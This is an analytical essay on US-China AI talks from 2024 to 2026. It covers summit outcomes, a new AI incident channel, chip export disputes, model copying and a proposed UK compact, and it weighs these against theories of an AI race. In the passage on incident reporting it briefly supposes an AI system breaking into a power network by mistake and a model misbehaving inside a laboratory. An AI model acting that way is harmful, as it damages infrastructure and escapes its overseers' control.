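American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer says the talks failed because the two sides expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took office two months later and never scheduled a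 second round of talks, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model that could find security flaws experts had missed for decades. According to Lizzi Lee in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure stayed exposed.

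Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry said they had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", while Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase the Chinese government also used. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington and Beijing meant different things by the phrase.

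Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, negotiators held talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the visit, each government published its own version of the result. The table compares the American wording, from the White House's September *Fact Sheet* (2026) as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese wording, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

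| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

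"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the new dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list of outcomes doesn't mention this agreement and keeps the term AI. Neither government defined an "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*; Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

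In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on AI, said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and neither Xinhua's report of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks about it mention a separate exchange.

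The day after Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, saying both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese version is much weaker. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it presents this as his view rather than an agreement with Trump, and doesn't mention weapons. Xinhua was willing to announce agreements from the meeting, since the same report records one to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

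Trump and Xi could have put their understanding on military AI in writing, as they did for nuclear war in their Shenzhen declaration with President Putin, which Reuters reported. There is only Bessent's word for it, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

### How each leader describes the contest

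In September, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month, with Xi at the White House, Trump said that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, according to a paraphrase by Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). Sputnik also reports Xi as saying that the two countries compete over AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other.

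These statements are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. Trump was talking to the press in one case and to a guest in the other. China is short of advanced chips, so Xi would ask the United States to lower its guard whether or not he thought AI had only one winner. Bessent's remarks are weak evidence for a similar reason. He said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", as one would expect the leading side to say.

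Bessent's claim doesn't fit the record. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks made no progress, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. This lead hardly changed, so it can't explain why talks restarted in 2026. Mythos is a better explanation because it gave both governments something new to fear, although the easing of the trade war also helped.

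### The chips China did not buy

The two governments' actions on chips are more revealing than their leaders' statements. When the United States approved exports of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips in January 2026, it asked for a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. By May it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all. Fudan University reported later that month that Nvidia had not delivered any. In November Bessent still described "a paucity of orders".

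Trump said that the Chinese "want to develop their own" chips. Fudan University blames the American terms, which raised fears that someone might tamper with the chips during testing and would have given Washington a cut of China's spending on computing. Lee says that Chinese officials who want faster AI development disagree with security officials who fear depending on the United States. In the same DigiChina forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs adds that because the chips come from Taiwan, buying them would tie China's AI industry more closely to the island.

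All this is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a race with one winner. If the two governments believed that computing power would decide who dominates the world, the United States should not have offered China three-quarters of a million good chips, and China should have bought them all. An American official could reply that second-tier chips don't threaten the lead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made that distinction, saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

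China's reluctance is easier for realists to explain. They expect a state to pass up a useful trade that would make it depend on a rival, and China seems to have done that. But Beijing may also have been holding out for better terms, and outsiders can't tell whether it refused on principle or only rejected the current offer. Fudan University writes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market.

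The episode also affects what the United States can trade. In the last section's invented example, the end of American chip controls was worth 8 to China, enough for it to accept foreign inspectors. If Beijing doesn't want H200s on American terms, offering more of them won't persuade it to accept inspections. The United States would have to offer better chips, chipmaking equipment or a promise not to impose new restrictions without warning, and it would give up more with any of these.

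### Rented chips and copied models

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips, under a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *The Business Times* reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. So at least some Chinese companies badly want American computing power, whatever their government thinks of buying it.

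The rule gave the United States something it could later offer to relax, but there is no sign that the United States asked China for anything before adopting it. Bessent treated chip access and military AI as separate subjects. He said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview said that remote access to chips had been curtailed.

The other dispute is about copying. In a memo issued before the Beijing summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. *The Next Web* reported that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, on 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit. Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

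Copying American models is close to zero-sum, since whatever it adds to Chinese models reduces the American lead. The two countries could still make a deal in which the United States restored some access to rented chips and China punished companies that copied. American labs can often spot accounts that are harvesting their models' answers, so they would have some idea whether China was keeping its promise. But proving who was behind the accounts would be harder, and the Chinese government might say that it couldn't stop the copying.

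The two countries do have one agreement that requires restraint, a trade truce reached in autumn 2025. China suspended some of its export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and the United States eased some of its controls on chips. In September the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Each gives up real leverage, but it can read the other's new regulations on the day they appear and retaliate within the week, which it could not do in response to a secret training run.

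### What each agreement would cost

| Item | What a government would give up | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Almost nothing | Both governments affirmed it in 2024 |
| Regular talks on AI | Officials' time | Both announced them |
| Channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy about its own accidents | Agreed, with "incident" undefined |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Little, unless machines decide much faster | Announced by the United States only |
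| Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Possibly the freedom to publish models | Discussed in May, with no published terms |
| Limits on training | Speed | Nothing agreed |
| Inspections | Secrets | Nothing agreed |

Each government would probably keep its promise on nuclear launches even without the other's promise, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. This matters because satellites can't be used to check whether a person or a program gave an order.

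Military AI in general is different because, in a fight between swarms of drones, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cheat. Bessent's wording avoids the problem by covering only "major" operations. It also requires only that a human be "involved", and an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved.

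Bessent's idea of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors" could hurt China more than the United States, even though both countries appear to share an interest in it. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. Fudan University describes publishing models as one of the ways Chinese AI is spreading around the world. A ban on publishing the most capable models would therefore take away a Chinese strength but barely affect American companies that already keep their best models private.

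The incident channel should be useful for accidents that the other country could mistake for an attack, but not for those that no outsider would notice. Suppose a Chinese AI system breaks into an American power company's network by mistake, and both countries would lose 100 if Washington took it for an attack. If a warning cuts the chance of that from 5% to 1%, it saves China 4 on average, so China should send one if the admission would do it less than 4 in harm. The admission does little harm if American investigators would have traced the break-in to China anyway. But if a model misbehaves inside a laboratory and no outsider knows, a warning reveals a weakness and prevents no misunderstanding. People who fear losing control of AI would most like governments to report this second kind of accident.

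### Which view expected this

Several observers correctly forecast that the talks would bring limited progress. After the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

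All three main views can explain talks that produce no limits on AI, so these forecasts don't settle which view is right. If only one country can win the AI race, neither government will accept a limit, but both can talk without giving anything up. If the hard part is agreeing on terms and enforcing them, governments will agree only on measures that need neither. If both sides lose by racing, they should want limits, but they may need years to build trust and ways to verify compliance.

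Suppose someone thought the three views equally likely and gave the result a 90% chance under each of the first two and a 60% chance under the third. After two years of talks, that person should put the first two at 37.5% each and the third at 25%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give much the same answer. The record counts a little against the idea that shared danger is already driving policy, and it is almost no help in judging whether the other two views are right.

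The United States and China do not seem to be holding out for better terms, as in Fearon's model. A government can hold out only once there is a deal to argue over, and neither has publicly proposed a limit on training that the other then rejected. Fearon's other point, that governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they can't enforce, fits the talks better, but deadlock fits them equally well.

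American officials have also ruled out some kinds of deal in advance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing globally, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

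### A leader who wants to win and to sign

Trump's talk of winning doesn't rule out a deal, and he has bargained over things that other presidents treated as non-negotiable. He offered China chips that Washington had withheld, in exchange for a share of the revenue. Feifei Hung, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes his approach to Taiwan as transactional, with arms sales as leverage. Trump might find it easier than a more cautious president would to offer China something it wants in return for inspections.

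The same habit makes his promises less reliable. A president who treats every commitment as negotiable may reopen an AI agreement when he gets a better offer, and China would have to allow for that. Trump also presents the relationship as personal. In Shenzhen he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). His term ends in January 2029, and Plan A would need to last until 2040. If an understanding depends on him, both sides know when it will end and have a reason to prepare for that. A formal treaty would more easily outlast his presidency, but it would need the Senate's approval.

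### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

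Xi and Bessent already say they want human oversight. Disclosing incidents would extend the US-China channel to other countries. Independent checks would go further than anything the US and China have announced, because they could reveal secrets.

A British draft might be judged more fairly than one from the United States or China, since people think less of proposals that come from an opponent. But Britain is an American ally, so Beijing may not see it as neutral, and the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Including more countries would also not make the United States and China less afraid of each other, since neither is racing Britain.

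Other countries could matter more as enforcers. Only a few places make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and several of these are outside the United States and China. In RAND's example with a shared loss of 1, a country gained 0.6 by breaking a deal to hold back. If the supplier countries promised to cut off whichever side cheated, and the cheater would lose more than 0.6 as a result, the deal would hold. But most of these suppliers depend on the United States for protection, so China would doubt that they would ever cut off the Americans.

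Adding members also adds demands, as the dispute over including China in a successor to New START has shown. The Compact might do the most good by starting with Britain and a few other willing countries. If they let independent inspectors into their laboratories, they could learn how much confidential information an inspection reveals before the United States and China had to risk one.

### Events that would tell the views apart

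The next few months will test whether the US and China can keep up restraint while competing over AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January. If China answers the new rule on rented chips by restricting rare earths again, restraint will have failed even where each country can see what the other is doing. Another extension of the truce would suggest that restraint can still hold under those conditions. Other events would test the three views more directly.

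| Event | View it would support |
|---|---|
| One government rejects a limit that both could verify and that preserves the present balance | AI has one winner |
| The United States stops offering China even second-tier chips, and China buys all the foreign computing power it can | AI has one winner |
| Both governments accept a costly limit soon after a serious AI accident | Both sides lose by racing |
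| A serious accident happens, both governments acknowledge it, and both speed up | Against the view that shared danger will produce restraint |
| Talks on a limit begin, then stall over whose chips or models it should count | The hard part is dividing the gains |
| Better monitoring technology arrives and a limit follows within a year or two | The hard part is enforcement |

Some smaller signs would appear sooner. If China sends engineers instead of diplomats to the next round of the AI Dialogue, the two sides will at least be discussing the same subject, which they did not do in Geneva. If either government uses the incident channel to report an accident the other could not have discovered, it will have given up a secret to address a shared danger, which neither has yet done in these talks. If a draft limit on AI training is leaked, its terms will matter more than anything Trump or Xi says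 about it, because they will show what each government wanted in return.
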